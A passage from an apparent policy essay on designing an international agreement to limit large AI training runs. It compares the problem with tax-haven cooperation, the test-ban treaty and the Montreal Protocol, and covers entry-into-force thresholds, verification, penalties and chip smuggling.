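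EU governments delayed automatic reporting of savings but kept their older duty to exchange information. A small computing host could similarly commit to record-keeping unconditionally and attach a level-playing-field condition only to the agreement's limit. Other governments could then judge its sincerity by whether it kept the records.

### When an agreement should take effect

An agreement can protect its first members by taking effect only when enough others have joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names 44 states that must all ratify it first. The United States and China signed but have not ratified, India and Pakistan have not signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature. The Bahamian condition of 2002 also allowed holdouts to keep a commitment from taking effect.

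The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, instead needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's estimated consumption of the chemicals in 1986. It took effect on schedule on 1 January 1989. Because the condition named no state, only a state that consumed more than a third of the total could have blocked the treaty alone.

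AI computing is much more concentrated, so the same rule would work differently. On Epoch AI's figures, an agreement with a two-thirds threshold could not start without the United States, but could start with the United States as its only large member. A three-quarters threshold would require only three percentage points more than the US share, and these could come from anywhere. China's membership would also be necessary only if the threshold exceeded 90 per cent. At 91 per cent, the United States and China would still need countries with half of the rest of the world's computing to join, so a group of smaller hosts could block the agreement.

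An AI agreement would also need to update its figures every year instead of relying on a fixed base year, because countries' shares of computing power can change quickly. If the computing power sold each year is 2.5 times the previous year's, the latest year's chips make up about 60 per cent of the total stock, ignoring chips that owners retire. A country with 2 per cent of the stock that bought 10 per cent of the next year's chips would then hold almost 7 per cent. Negotiators could use 1986 as a base year for the ozone treaty because shares changed less over a few years.

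The parties would also have to decide which country each data centre counts toward. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia would be part of Malaysia's share if counted by location and America's if counted by ownership. Counting by location is probably better for a limit on training runs, since inspectors need access to the building. Either way, the agreement should name the body that does the counting, which the commitment letters of 2002 did not do. A country that benefits from delay should not be able to decide alone whether others have done enough, or to veto that decision.

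It may be best to set a separate condition for when each duty takes effect. Record-keeping and inspections could start once a modest group of hosts has joined, because they are useful even with partial coverage. A limit on training would miss most large runs without the United States and China, so the agreement could name both countries and delay the limit until they join. At a minimum, it could set a threshold that can be met only if the United States and many others join. The limit should also have a review date. Otherwise, as the history of the test-ban treaty suggests, members could cite an absent power for decades as the reason it hasn't taken effect.

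### Penalties, and proof that members have acted

An AI agreement could copy the OECD's 2001 rule on the equal timing of penalties, but members could comply, as the OECD did, by penalising nobody. The EU backed down over the United States' refusal to join the CRS, which gives little reason to think that members of an AI agreement would punish the United States.

Members might do better with a rule about products. If they refused to let anyone sell access to a model trained above the limit, the rule would apply equally to a model from Malaysia and one from Texas, starting on the same date, and members would not have to put any country on a list. But their own businesses would lose access to the most capable models, so governments would be under constant pressure to grant exceptions. Members would also need a way to learn how much computing a foreign developer had used.

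The Montreal Protocol is a possible model for treating countries that comply without joining. It banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties, but allowed an exception for a non-party that had supplied data on its compliance and that the members found to be in full compliance. An AI agreement could make the same exception for a government that is willing to limit training but cannot get a treaty through its parliament. It would then be harder for a host country to claim that it stayed out only because of the agreement's form.

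A test that counted AI laws or signed pledges would be as easy to pass as the OECD's 2009 threshold of twelve agreements. Better evidence would be a complete register of large data centres, records of who rented the chips and for how long, and the results of unannounced inspections. The most convincing evidence would be the first time a host refused a profitable computing run.

American policymakers are increasingly interested in location verification, which helps regulators find out where a chip is. Tavenner (2026) discusses it in *Should We Track AI Chips?* as a way to detect smuggling. Location verification would help keep a register of data centres accurate, but it would not catch the developer in the example, because all 100,000 chips are where their owner says they are. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing and for whom.

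The agreement's progress reports should also count the countries outside it. If they left out non-members, as the OECD's success rate for the CRS does, they could show perfect compliance for an agreement that included every host except the United States and China, while more than 80 per cent of the world's computing remained unrestricted. Reporting the share of all computing under inspection would be less misleading.

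### How AI computing differs from bank accounts

A small island could become a tax haven at almost no cost by passing a few laws, and a new haven could replace one that closed. An AI haven needs power stations, buildings and chips, and the chips come from very few suppliers. Carnegie Endowment researchers estimate that the largest American technology companies alone will spend about 670 billion dollars on computing in one year. New AI havens should therefore appear more slowly than new tax havens did, and suppliers have a means of stopping them, withholding chips, that had no equivalent against bank secrecy.

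Control over chips is still imperfect. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap fits other evidence that Malaysia has served as a smuggling route, though it does not prove smuggling.

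The smuggled chips amounted to about 3 per cent of the world's stock. A tax agreement that missed only 3 per cent of hidden wealth would be a great success. But the run in the example needs less than half of one per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, so the smuggled chips would be enough for six such runs at once if their owners could connect them. Cutting off a small host's supply of new chips would hurt its business but would not prevent such a run if the host already had enough chips.

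Tax authorities can also repair much of the damage afterwards. If Clara Holm's account comes to light after five years, she can pay the tax she owes with interest and penalties. But a developer that has trained a forbidden model can copy it to other countries in a few hours, and the host's later promise to comply does not remove those copies. How much this matters depends on how dangerous the model is. If the agreement aims only to slow development, a few breaches reduce its benefit, much as undeclared accounts reduce tax revenue, but if it aims to prevent a catastrophe that a single model could cause, one determined haven could defeat it.

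A small host has a reason to comply that a tax haven never had. The Bahamas lost nothing when a French dentist evaded tax through Singapore, but a disaster caused by a dangerous model could harm the small host's own people. The host should therefore want the limit to work, and might join for less compensation than a financial centre would ask. But its compliance would protect its people very little if the major powers continued developing such models, so it also has reason to insist that they join.

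Military interests make that membership harder to obtain. Switzerland could give up bank secrecy without weakening its defences, and the United States gains mainly money from staying outside the CRS. Morrison Foerster describes American chip controls as part of an effort to limit the computing available to Chinese companies for advanced models that have both military and civilian uses. A government with that concern will be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into its largest data centres, and penalties from small hosts are unlikely to change its mind. The United States and China would more probably reach an agreement because they feared each other's systems, or feared losing control of their own, than because of complaints about fairness.
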